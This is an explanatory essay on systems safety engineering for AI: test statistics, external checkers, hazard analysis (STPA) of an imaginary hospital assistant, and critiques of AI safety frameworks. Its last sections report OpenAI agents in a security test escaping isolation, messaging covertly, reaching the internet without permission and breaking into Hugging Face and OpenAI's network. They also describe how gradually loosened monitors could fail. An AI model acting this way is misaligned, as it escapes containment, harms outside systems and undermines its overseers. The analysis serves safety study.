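| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 | 50,000 |

An AI company can run three million trials, because it can run many copies of a model at once. Judging the answers is harder, and at a minute each would take 25 people a year. A company can use another AI model as the judge, but if the judge misses half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. If the judge has the same blind spots as the model being tested, it may miss nearly all of the failures.

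The trials must also be a random sample of real use, and test questions seldom are. Suppose one pharmacy message in a hundred comes from a relative writing on a patient's behalf, the assistant gives a dangerous answer to one in a thousand of those, and the testers included no such messages. Even if the assistant passed three million tests without an error, its overall failure rate would be at least one in 100,000, ten times the target. The International AI Safety Report, as Dobbe quotes it, says that existing assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. Independent trials are also hard to obtain, since three million rewordings of a thousand questions amount to far fewer than three million independent trials.

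A model's failure rate also depends on how hard people try to make it misbehave, because they can look for the rare input that works, then repeat it and share it. Attacks that get round a model's restrictions are called jailbreaks. McDermid and colleagues noted in January 2025 that jailbreak tests had success rates in the tens of per cent, while engineers of hazardous systems may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations. They didn't conclude that the models were unacceptable, because that depends on what a successful jailbreak leads to in a particular use.

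Updates weaken the evidence further. Clean trials are evidence about the version tested, and developers change their models often. Customers may also adapt a model after buying it. A strict tester would start the count of clean trials again after every update. McDermid and colleagues observe that traditional safety engineering concentrates on the decision to put a system into service and gives later updates less scrutiny, which suits an aircraft better than a chat assistant.

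With ordinary software, engineers don't have to start again, because they can reason from the code. If they can show that a change affects only the colour of a button, the old evidence about doses still holds. If they can show that the program handles every weight between 40 and 120 kilograms in the same way, a few tests cover them all. Nobody can yet reason like this about a large model. As Khlaaf puts it, a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore say that external tests, such as random testing and deliberate attacks, give "very low confidence" in models that people don't understand.

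A company can also spoil the statistics by repeating a test until the model passes. It then cannot use the rule of three, which requires counting failures as well as successes. The AlgoSoc article warns that AI companies could treat their own tests as the Peanut Corporation of America did. That company's chief executive had staff retest peanuts contaminated with salmonella until a test came back negative, and nine people died.

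This step is strong where a failure would be severe and nothing else would prevent it. Many uses are not like that, and a thousand trials without a failure may be enough for an assistant that suggests film titles. The number of trials a model needs depends on the system around it, so no test of the model alone can establish that number.

### Checking the model from outside

If neither inspection nor testing gives engineers enough confidence in a component, they can put something they trust next to it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe a choice between "safe AI", where developers try to make the model itself trustworthy, and "safe use of AI", where designers treat the model as an untrusted part and check what it does from outside. They think attention has moved towards safe AI, and that this is the wrong direction.

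The arithmetic supports them. Suppose the pharmacy wants a dangerous dose to reach a patient less than once in a million replies. Without a check, the assistant needs about three million clean trials. Now suppose a simple program compares every dose with a table of safe limits and catches at least 99 of every 100 dangerous doses. The assistant then only needs to fail less than once in 10,000 replies, which takes about 30,000 clean trials to show. Testing the program takes about 300 more, each with a dangerous dose that it has to catch. The total amount of testing falls by a factor of nearly a hundred, even though the model is no better.

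The calculation works only if the assistant and the program don't tend to fail on the same replies. If both rely on the same out-of-date patient weight, the program will pass doses it was meant to stop. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a designer cannot simply assume that two safeguards fail independently. McDermid and colleagues apply this to proposals to use one AI model to check another. Two models trained on the same data probably have similar limitations, so the second may approve the first one's mistakes.

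A checker can often be much simpler than the thing it checks. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers protect a nuclear reactor by monitoring a few quantities, such as temperature, flow and pressure, without needing a detailed picture of the core. A table of safe doses is a similarly simple checker. But it can't catch a reply that tells a patient to stop taking her tablets once she feels better, because the reply contains no number to compare with the table. Catching that advice takes an understanding of medicine and language, which may require more AI.

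Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some AI systems are hard to check from outside. At one end of their scale are machines such as self-driving cars, where ordinary engineering surrounds the AI and can guard against its errors. At the other end are general assistants that write programs, do research or operate a computer. They say it is hard to specify what a correct result would be for these assistants, and so hard to check for one. This makes external checking weakest for the models that companies are giving the most freedom.

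The two authors also overstate their conclusion. They call work on a model's internal tuning "welcome and necessary", though insufficient, but then end by urging people to stop trying to align AI models. The first statement fits their argument better. In the pharmacy calculation, the program relaxed the assistant's target from one failure in a million replies to one in 10,000, and a careless model would miss even the easier target.

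### Why the critics object to safety frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks start from capability thresholds. McDermid and colleagues examined the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework, which set thresholds for four capabilities: a model gaining resources to run more copies of itself, helping to make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. They write that these are not hazards or failure modes in the safety engineering sense. Nobody can judge the risk from a model that can acquire computers for itself without knowing the application, because it might use them to draw cats, to look for early signs of cancer, or to cause great harm.

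A hazard in Leveson's sense would be, for example, a customer of an AI service having workable instructions for a pathogen without anyone at the company knowing. An analyst who starts from this hazard would ask who can open an account, who reads the alerts, and whether laboratory suppliers check their buyers, whereas a threshold leads mostly to questions about the model, such as how it scored and whether it refuses.

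Safety engineers still see a use for capability thresholds. McDermid and colleagues compare them to what aviation calls particular risks, events that can damage many parts of a system at once. The standard example is an engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines. An aircraft designer has to plan for a burst engine on any route, and a government might similarly plan for a model that can automate cyberattacks in any industry. On this view, thresholds are a list of serious events to prepare for, and each system still has to be analyzed.

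The critics disagree about how much layered protection the frameworks already contain. Bloomfield and Rushby reported in February 2025 that none of the company or government frameworks they had examined mentioned independent guards or several layers of defence. They found only weak tests and adjustments to the model, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. A month earlier, McDermid and colleagues had written that OpenAI's combination of training and guardrails came close to the layered controls that engineers use.

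Khlaaf objects that AI companies have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering and weakened it. According to the AI Now Institute, she has led safety audits of systems from drones to nuclear power plants, and at OpenAI she led the safety evaluation of Codex, an AI model that writes computer code. Her 2023 paper criticised the use of "red teaming". In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the phrase has come to mean prompting a model for harmful outputs and then adjusting it, which she says engineers would call stress testing. Such a test can find bad outputs, but it doesn't show how well anybody would respond to an attack.

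Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) made the charge broader and more political in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which describes a "safety revisionism" in the industry. Their main example is the safety case. Traditionally, somebody first decides how much risk is tolerable, and engineers then use the safety case to argue that a system stays within that limit in a stated application. Google DeepMind's framework, they write, uses the safety case to set the target and lists it among the safeguards. They compare this with older industries, where a safety function has a numerical target, such as failing no more than once in every hundred or thousand times it is needed. Developers' promises that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" include no such number, and the terms are often undefined.

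Khlaaf and Myers West's deeper concern is who decides how much risk is acceptable. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy experts should estimate risks, while the public and its representatives decide which ones to accept. A company that writes its own thresholds both estimates the risks and decides which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West are especially worried about military uses, where a buyer may take familiar terms as proof that a system meets established standards.

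Comparing the documents clearly shows that companies have given these terms new meanings, but it is harder to show that they did so to lower standards. Khlaaf and Myers West write that the weakening may be inadvertent. Feakins and colleagues find many of the same misuses in the research on AI safety cases, but they credit that research with rigour and want to repair it. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) provides some independent support. It analyses AI companies' public statements on safety and finds that their language strengthens the companies' legitimacy and presents safety as experimental and forward-looking. This is evidence of how companies present themselves, but it doesn't establish whether their models or products are less safe as a result.

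### What developers answer

AI developers cannot know every use of a model in advance, so they test for the abilities that would be most dangerous if misused. Google DeepMind, for example, intends its evaluations to give early warning, so that researchers have time to develop safeguards before a model reaches a capability threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby call it plausible to plan for the worst case when the application is unknown, and they admit that their own method is difficult to apply to general models. But they object that the companies never explained how they chose those worst cases over everyday ones in health care, law or education.

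One form of the developers' argument does avoid the problem of context. In 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen proposed four kinds of argument for an AI safety case. The simplest is inability, meaning that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. If that is true, developers don't need to analyze particular settings. But the argument covers only the outcomes listed as unacceptable, and McDermid and colleagues doubt how strong it can be while nobody fully understands the model. It also stops working once models become capable enough. Developers then have to argue that their safeguards will hold or that the model will behave well, and both depend on where and how people use it.

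Clymer and colleagues mean much the same by a safety case as the engineers do, so the engineers' complaint is partly about how AI researchers apply an idea both sides accept. Feakins and colleagues note that Clymer's group focuses on the decision to deploy a model but says others could adapt the method to decisions about training.

The companies' most recent answer is outside testing. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body (eNCA, *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount*, 2026). The body would test advanced models before release (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" and proposed a body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

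Independent testers would be a good way to stop a company from repeating tests until it likes the result, and they could hold back test questions so that developers could not train for them. But the new body would still test models, so it would not find the patient whose recorded weight is out of date. It also does not satisfy Khlaaf. According to AI Now Institute's *Related Press*, Khlaaf argued in *Nature* that month that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as aviation and banking do.

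She also has a system-level explanation for the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. She told Bloomberg that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the agents well short of Hugging Face's data. If she is right, the control that failed was outside the model. But less capable agents could not have carried out the attack, so OpenAI would have learned how strong its containment had to be by testing its agents' abilities.

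### Putting model tests to use

The five steps establish that evidence about a model is not enough to show that a deployed system is safe. That evidence is still useful, as most of the engineers say. A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because three million clean trials may still miss a danger, while one successful jailbreak proves that a designer cannot rely on the model's refusals alone.

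McDermid and colleagues propose that developers pass on what they learn about how their models go wrong. One well-known weakness is that models often do worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. This is too general to be a hazard, but an analyst of a particular system can turn it into specific questions. If a self-driving car trained on French roads is to be used in Germany, the analyst can ask whether German signs look different, whether signs that look alike mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, so that the car will recognise them from the same distance. This analysis needs both the developer's knowledge of the model and the carmaker's knowledge of the roads.

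Safety engineers would have the developer write a safety argument about the general model, covering its dangerous abilities, safeguards and test results. The company that deploys a system would write a larger argument about the hazards of the whole system, which includes the people who oversee it. The developer's argument would be one part of this larger one. Domain regulators, such as shipping authorities, would examine uses in their own industries, while a national AI regulator would advise them and watch for failures that could affect many industries.

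Under this arrangement, the pharmacy chain would need to know how often the assistant gets doses wrong, on which kinds of message, in which version, and whether the developer will tell it before the next update. With those facts, and without a promise that the assistant is safe, it could decide what the dose checker has to catch and how many drafts a pharmacist can safely review in an hour.

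## How does a hazard analysis of a whole system work?

A hospital that wants to know how many AI-drafted prescriptions a pharmacist can safely review in a day can't find the answer in the AI's test scores. It has to search the whole arrangement for trouble, including the software, the staff and the managers. STPA is Leveson's procedure for that search. She and her colleague John Thomas teach it in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), in four steps:

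1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Find the unsafe control actions.
4. Trace the loss scenarios, which are the circumstances that could bring those unsafe actions and hazards about.

Analysts write safety constraints as they go. Some later papers treat this as a separate step, including *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI that learns by trial and error. Starting before anybody has designed the system is best, because changes are still cheap. Analysts go back to earlier steps whenever a later one turns up something new.

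This section uses an imaginary hospital as its example, with invented numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The hospital's doctors use an assistant built on a language model. A doctor tells the assistant what she wants to prescribe, and the assistant reads the patient's record and drafts an order with the medicine, the dose and how often to give it. The doctor signs the draft and a pharmacist reviews it. Ordering software then releases the approved order to the ward, where a nurse gives the medicine. An outside supplier provides the model and updates it from time to time.

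### Step 1: losses and hazards

The hospital's stakeholders pick two losses:

- L1: a patient dies or is injured.
- L2: confidential information about a patient leaks.

The team that designs the ordering process controls everything from the doctor's request to the release of the order, but not what happens on the wards. It draws the system boundary there and lists three hazards:

- H1: a patient has an active order for a medicine or dose outside the limits for their weight, kidney function, allergies and other medicines (leads to L1).
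- H2: a patient has no active order for a medicine at the time they need it (leads to L1).
- H3: somebody with no right to see a patient's record can read it (leads to L2).

Most of Leveson and Thomas's rules for writing hazards keep analysts from narrowing their search too soon. A hazard must describe the whole system, not one of its parts. An AI team might naturally write "The model invents a dose", but that is only one possible cause of H1. A team that started from it would look for ways to stop the model inventing doses, and might never think of the doctor who opens the wrong patient's record. The rules also exclude the word "unsafe", because "The patient has an unsafe order" doesn't tell anybody which orders to prevent. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than seven to ten hazards, since analysts can divide them into finer ones later.

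The team reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint. For H1, the constraint is that every active order must be within the patient's limits. A second kind of constraint covers what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. If an order outside the limits becomes active, staff must find it and stop it before the next dose. Neither constraint names a solution, such as installing a dose checker, because the team doesn't know yet whether that is what the hospital needs.

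H1 and H2 conflict. Slower, more careful review makes H1 less likely, but it also makes patients wait longer for their medicines, which makes H2 more likely. If analysts listed only wrong doses, they would always recommend more checking.

### Step 2: who directs whom

Analysts usually draw the control structure as a diagram. The hospital's looks like this in words:

| Controller | Commands it can give | Feedback it receives |
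|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | Sets staffing and the review rate (how many drafts each pharmacist must review an hour); chooses which wards use the assistant | Waiting times; number of drafts that pharmacists correct; reports of harm |
| Doctor | Requests a draft; changes, signs or cancels it | The draft; the patient's record; visits to the patient |
| Pharmacist | Approves, corrects or rejects a signed draft | A review screen with the draft and a tick if it passed the software's check |
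| Ordering software | Releases an approved order to the ward; blocks any dose above a fixed adult maximum | The boxes filled in on the order; the pharmacist's decision |
| Model's supplier | Updates the model that the assistant runs on | Its own tests; customers' complaints |

An entry in the second column means only that the controller has a way to give the command. The diagram doesn't imply that anyone obeys, or that the feedback is accurate or arrives on time. It also leaves out physical details, so at this stage it doesn't matter whether the pharmacist approves an order with a mouse or by telephone.

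Analysts work out what feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. The pharmacist is responsible for stopping doses that a patient can't tolerate. Many medicines leave the body through the kidneys, so she needs a recent blood test to know how well the patient's kidneys are working. Her row in the table doesn't include one. Leveson and Thomas observe that drawing the structure is sometimes enough to make a flaw like this obvious.

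Another weak spot in the table is that the doctor and the supplier both direct the assistant but have no contact with each other. The supplier could change overnight how the assistant writes drafts without any doctor knowing. Engineers know this problem from machines with two operators, where each may be wrong about what the other has done.

### Step 3: commands that lead to a hazard

For each command, analysts consider the four ways a controller can cause a hazard. The controller can fail to give the command; give it, or give too much or too little of it; give it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or, if the command continues over time, keep it up too long or stop too soon.

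Leveson and Thomas use an aircraft's automatic brakes to show why every entry must include the context. A brake command is necessary on landing but dangerous during take-off, so it can't be called safe or unsafe without knowing when it is given. A full entry names the controller, the type of unsafe action, the command, the context and the hazard. Here is the hospital's table for two of its commands.

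| Command | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Lasts too long or stops too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist approves a draft | Pharmacist does not approve a correct draft for a medicine the patient needs within the hour (H2) | Pharmacist approves a draft when the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys (H1) | Pharmacist approves a draft before the morning's blood results arrive, when the dose depends on them (H1), or after the first dose was due (H2) | Not applicable, because approval is a single act |
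| Management sets the review rate | Management sets no new rate when a pharmacist is off sick and drafts pile up (H2) | Management sets a rate that leaves too little time to compare the draft with the record (H1), or one so low that urgent drafts wait overnight (H2) | Management raises the rate before a new dose check is working (H1) | Management keeps an emergency rate in force after a flu outbreak has ended (H1) |

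Analysts ask the same four questions about a manager as about a brake controller, so the analysis covers decisions that no test of the model could examine.

The contexts describe facts rather than beliefs. The pharmacist's entry is "when the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys" and not "when she wrongly thinks the kidneys are healthy", because her belief is a cause, and analysts identify causes in the last step. They also keep an entry when a safeguard already exists. The ordering software blocks doses above the adult maximum, but a dose below that maximum can still be too high for a patient with failing kidneys. Analysts using STPA assume the worst case throughout, which makes the list long.

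Leveson and Thomas write that the four types are provably complete. That is plausible for the types, since a command is either missing or given, and a given command can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the team still has to think of the contexts, and a team with no kidney specialist might fill in the same table without considering the kidneys.

### Step 4: how it could happen

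Analysts now work backwards from each entry to find what could cause it. A controller may give an unsafe command because it has broken down, because its rule for deciding is wrong, because another controller gave it a bad instruction, or because its process model (its picture of what it controls) doesn't match the facts. A safe command can also go wrong on its way to the thing being controlled. Of the two scenarios below, one shows an unsafe command and the other a safe command that goes wrong on the way.

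In one scenario, a patient is taking gentamicin, an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys, and her kidneys get worse overnight. The assistant drafts the day's order at seven in the morning, but the laboratory doesn't post new results until nine. The draft therefore relies on yesterday's blood test, and the dose is right for yesterday's kidney function but not today's. The review screen shows a green tick, which means only that the dose is below the adult maximum, but the pharmacist thinks the software has checked the patient's kidneys as well. She has about a minute for each draft, so she approves the order without opening the full record.

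In the other, the doctor and the pharmacist both make the right decision. The supplier has updated the model, and the assistant now writes how often to give the medicine in a free-text note instead of in the box meant for it. The doctor and the pharmacist read "every 24 hours" in the note and approve a correct order. The ordering software doesn't read notes, so it fills the empty box with its standard interval of eight hours, and the patient gets three times the intended amount.

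Leveson and Thomas insist on whole scenarios because a list of separate causes doesn't show how the causes combine. In such a list, "blood test one day old", "tick easy to misread" and "short review time" would each look like a minor problem.

Five constraints follow from the two scenarios:

- For medicines that leave the body through the kidneys, the ordering software must not offer a draft for approval until the record holds a kidney test from the same day.
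- The review screen must state which checks the software has made.
- The ordering software must reject an order with an empty box and never fill one in.
- The supplier must tell the hospital before it changes the model, and the hospital must run test orders through the whole chain, from request to release, before it uses the new version.
- Management must not raise the review rate without evidence that pharmacists still catch wrong drafts at that speed.

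The first of these would delay an urgent antibiotic for a patient with no blood test yet, which is H2, so the team has to add an exception for first doses. The supplier could also help, since a model that pointed out the age of the blood test might have prevented the gentamicin overdose, and a fixed format for drafts would have prevented the other accident. But a supplier wouldn't know about the green tick or the eight-hour default unless somebody told it. The hospital and the maker of its ordering software are wholly responsible for four of the five constraints.

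### The same model, eight times as many errors

Suppose the assistant drafts 400 orders a day and 0.5 per cent of them are wrong, so two drafts a day are wrong. Two pharmacists spend eight hours each on review and catch 90 per cent of the errors. On average, 0.2 wrong orders a day reach a patient, or one every five days.

The assistant is a success, and management extends it to more wards without hiring another pharmacist. The pharmacists now check 800 drafts a day. The model's error rate has not changed, so four drafts a day are wrong, but the pharmacists have half as long to check each one and catch only 60 per cent of the errors.

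| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a day | 400 | 800 |
| Wrong drafts a day (0.5 per cent) | 2 | 4 |
| Review time per draft | 2.4 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Share of wrong drafts caught | 90 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Wrong drafts caught a day | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Wrong orders reaching patients a day | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Eight times as many errors reach patients, because there are twice as many drafts and the hurried pharmacists miss 40 per cent of the wrong ones, up from 10 per cent. To get back to one error every five days by improving the model alone, the supplier would have to cut the model's error rate from one draft in 200 to one in 1,600. If the hospital doubled the number of pharmacists and they caught 90 per cent of the wrong drafts again, two errors would reach patients every five days.

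Management may not notice the problem from the feedback that the control structure gives it, which is the number of drafts that pharmacists correct. That number rises from 1.8 to 2.4 a day, which makes the pharmacists look more vigilant. As a share of all drafts, it falls from 4.5 to 3 per thousand, which makes the assistant look better. The figures are accurate, but both conclusions are wrong. Reports of harm would arrive eventually, but many wrong doses do no visible damage, and when one does, a doctor may attribute the damage to the patient's illness.

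The missing feedback is the share of wrong drafts that pharmacists catch. The hospital could measure it by planting, say, ten wrong drafts a day. Pharmacists would miss about five of the 50 planted in a working week at the old speed and about 20 at the new speed, so management would notice the change within days. But a planted draft that a pharmacist approves must never reach the ward, so the ordering software needs a new command, which must itself be analyzed in step 3.

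### How older methods differ

Engineers had several ways to look for hazards before STPA. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the parts of a system, ask how each could fail, and follow the effects. An FMEA of the hospital would include the assistant drafting a wrong dose and the laboratory link going down. It would be less likely to include the green tick or the default interval, because both work as their designers intended. Leveson and Thomas describe a real case of this kind on the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The motion of the ferries set off the device in the parked cars, although no part of any car had failed, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

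Fault trees, like STPA, start from the unwanted outcome, but they can also supply something that STPA doesn't, a probability. A wrong order reaches a patient if the draft is wrong and the pharmacist misses it, so the chance for each order is

0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005

which for 400 orders gives the 0.2 a day above. Multiplying assumes that the two events are independent, but the gentamicin overdose is a common-cause failure, since neither the assistant nor the pharmacist has the new blood test. Suppose that the 90 per cent figure comes from a trial with ordinary mistakes, and that one wrong draft in five comes from an old test, which the pharmacist never catches. Then 0.4 such errors a day reach patients, along with 10 per cent of the other 1.6. The total is 0.56 a day, nearly three times the original estimate. An analyst who knew about the blood tests could put them in the fault tree. STPA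 is a way of coming to know about them.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers devised for their plants, is closer to STPA. A team goes through the design with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", and asks what would happen if, for example, a pipe had no flow, too much flow, too little flow or reversed flow. If the team applied "more" and "late" to a dose, it would find several of the entries in the hospital's table. But the team looks for departures from what the designers intended, so it could miss the danger in the new review rate, which the hospital's management intended.

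Leveson and Thomas, who invented STPA, claim that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, in less time and for less money. As evidence, they cite presentations at workshops on their method. STPA leaves out probabilities because, they argue, people and software don't fail at random as a worn valve does, so an estimated failure rate would be misleading. The hospital can learn from STPA that the review rate can be dangerous, but not whether to spend its money on another pharmacist or a better review screen. Even rough probabilities would help with that choice.

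### A published analysis of a hospital warning system

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tests whether STPA suits AI products by applying it to three: a warning system for infections in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to sketch storyboards. The researchers chose systems that work in different ways and whose makers would talk to them. Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University did the analyses, following Leveson and Thomas's steps, and checked the hazards against the literature and with specialists.

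The warning system is the closest to the imaginary hospital. A Dutch hospital was developing it to predict late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection that premature babies can develop after their first week. Doctors find it hard to diagnose because the symptoms look like those of other conditions and a blood culture confirms it only once it is well advanced. Giving antibiotics on suspicion also has harmful effects. The algorithm was running in "shadow mode", producing predictions that doctors didn't act on.

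Rismani and colleagues drew separate boundaries around the collection of the training data, the development of the algorithm and its use on the ward, and listed 33 unsafe control actions. One easily missed hazard is in the data. Hospital records contain entries, such as certain tests, that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. An algorithm trained on them could score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion, without giving the doctor any earlier warning.

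On the ward, the analysis covered three relationships: the doctor ordering a blood test, the doctor diagnosing and prescribing, and the system raising an alarm. An alarm can be missing, false or late. Too many alarms can also lead doctors to ignore them or switch them off, and then miss a baby who is really ill. A developer who measured only how many infections the algorithm detects would be tempted to make the alarm more sensitive to catch more of them, which would make this problem worse.

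The most interesting result is that a hospital rule can change the analysis even if the algorithm stays the same. If doctors may use the alarm as they see fit, they are at the top of the control structure and the alarm is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the software moves above the doctors, the alarm becomes a command, and the list of control actions to examine changes. The same would happen in the imaginary hospital if management told doctors to accept the assistant's drafts unless they could give a written justification for changing them.

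In the insulin system, the algorithm sets the dose and its timing, a pump delivers it, and a sensor reports the patient's blood sugar. The patient supplies readings and receives insulin but doesn't control the system. All 17 unsafe control actions in that part of the study result in too much insulin or too little. For the image generators, Rismani and colleagues interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. They found that one reason a content filter might be badly set is that the product schedule might not leave the employee responsible for safety requirements enough time to review the training data before launch.

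They concluded that the four steps work for AI with some changes. The losses have to include things like privacy and an artist's creativity, and analysts have to allow for components that are tools in one setting and controllers in another. They also found a recurring kind of scenario that they regard as specific to AI, in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what a model does faster than anyone adapts the safeguards. The hospital's empty interval box is a small example of this.

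The study shows that an analyst can complete an STPA of an AI product and identify specific, sensible hazards. It doesn't show that other methods would have missed them. Rismani and colleagues argue that an audit of the sepsis algorithm alone could find its accuracy acceptable and overlook the doctor who misreads an alarm. That is surely right, since the audit wouldn't include the doctor, but they didn't carry out such an audit for comparison. They also couldn't check their lists against real accidents, because neither medical system was in routine use.

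Their diagram of the ward also leaves out nurses and parents for simplicity, although nurses spend more time with the babies than any other staff and could notice both a missed infection and a false alarm. The three authors admit the weakness that this omission illustrates, which is that the method lets an analyst include everyone who matters but doesn't require it. They recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds do the work and compare lists. They also concede that the method describes joint decisions poorly, such as a doctor and a pharmacist settling a dose together, because it treats every relationship as control and feedback.

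Newer analyses deal with products built on language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to write hazard analyses. Checking for the four types of unsafe control action revealed hazards such as a request to the model that nobody logs, two documents produced by different versions of the model without any notice, and a report that the tool emails before its errors are resolved. None of these is a fault of the model, so a better model would not remove them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) checks for the same four types inside a company whose software engineers work with a frontier model, including what happens when an engineer shuts the model down too late.

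## What do hazard analyses and accidents at AI developers show?

A developer that uses its own frontier models to write code, run experiments and test newer models controls almost everything that a hazard analysis would cover. Aurelio Carlucci of the University of Oxford and three colleagues published such an analysis, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, in June 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which allows a rough check on their findings.

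### An analysis built from public documents

Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic AI developer using the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on their models, and the laws of California and the EU. In their scenario, the company's software engineers work with an AI agent that can write and run code and propose changes to the company's own programs. The researchers assumed that the company already had reasonable safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of the agent's code, and a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment that limits what a program can reach). They then looked for ways people could still lose control, meaning that people could no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

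They used STPA and two related methods. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) looks for gaps in a concept of operations, a written account of how people intend to run a system. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) traces how normal variation in several activities can combine to cause an accident even if nothing breaks.

AI companies don't publish a concept of operations, so the researchers wrote one from their sources and set it out as a control structure with 21 rows. Each row has places for a controller, its command, the process it controls and the feedback it gets. They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The companies had published plenty about everyday monitoring. OpenAI, for example, had reported that an AI monitor covered about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. They had published much less about who makes decisions, and for four control actions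 the documents named nobody:

- keeping up to date the policy on what the model may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries for the state;
- pausing or restricting the model, or switching to a weaker one, if confidence in it drops;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

SB 53 requires both the quarterly summaries and the incident reports, so outsiders might expect to learn at least who is responsible for those. The companies may well have assigned all four jobs without publishing it. Carlucci and colleagues claim only that nobody outside the companies can check.

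They found a similar gap behind the technical safeguards. The documents describe the software that restricts an agent's commands, but not who writes the rules it enforces. Reviewers look at each change to the company's code by itself, so a long series of small exceptions, each reasonable, could loosen the rules a great deal without anyone approving the combined effect.

The researchers also report that the documents name an executive who can expand a model's use, by letting staff use it temporarily before a full audit, but no counterpart with the authority to reduce it. Their own table weakens this finding, because it also credits the same executive with decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. A narrower gap remains, since no document names a person who withdraws a model already in use when something goes wrong.

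In the FRAM analysis, the generic company's engineers, agent, code reviewers and monitoring system seem to be independent safeguards, but the same group sets the rules for all four. Over some months, staff grant exceptions, delete alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent writes more code. Each change saves time but reduces control. Because all four safeguards weaken together, a problem that gets past one is likely to get past the rest. This common-cause failure develops slowly and resembles the imaginary hospital's decision to give its pharmacists twice as many drafts. A new model can cause a similar problem overnight, because the company tuned its monitors to the old one.

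Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed companies' descriptions of their procedures, whereas FRAM is a method for observing how people really work. They neither ranked the hazards nor confirmed that any of them exists at a real company. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and they expect other analysts would draw a different control structure from the same documents. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that works against its controls.

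### What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published the fullest account of the July attack in a technical report on 26 August. The agents were running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and relied on isolation to prevent harm. Its staff had several chances to find out that the isolation was not working.

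| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI could see | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm; responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
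| 5 July | Staff investigating an outage found that an intruder had gained administrator control of a shared internal service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | An alarm went off about activity inside OpenAI's own network | OpenAI stopped the tests, found the connection and told Hugging Face |

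In STPA's terms, the decision of 27 June was an unsafe control action because nobody gave a stop command. The on-call staff had the facts about the messages, but their process model seems to have been that this was a noisy test rather than an escape. The leaders who dealt with the outage a week later had clear evidence of an intrusion but did not know what the internal team had seen in May. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the implications for containment "were not yet understood" when it resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

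The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own network triggered an alarm at the company. OpenAI describes this attack as separate from the events that led to the one on Hugging Face. Without the attack on its own network, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn that it was responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

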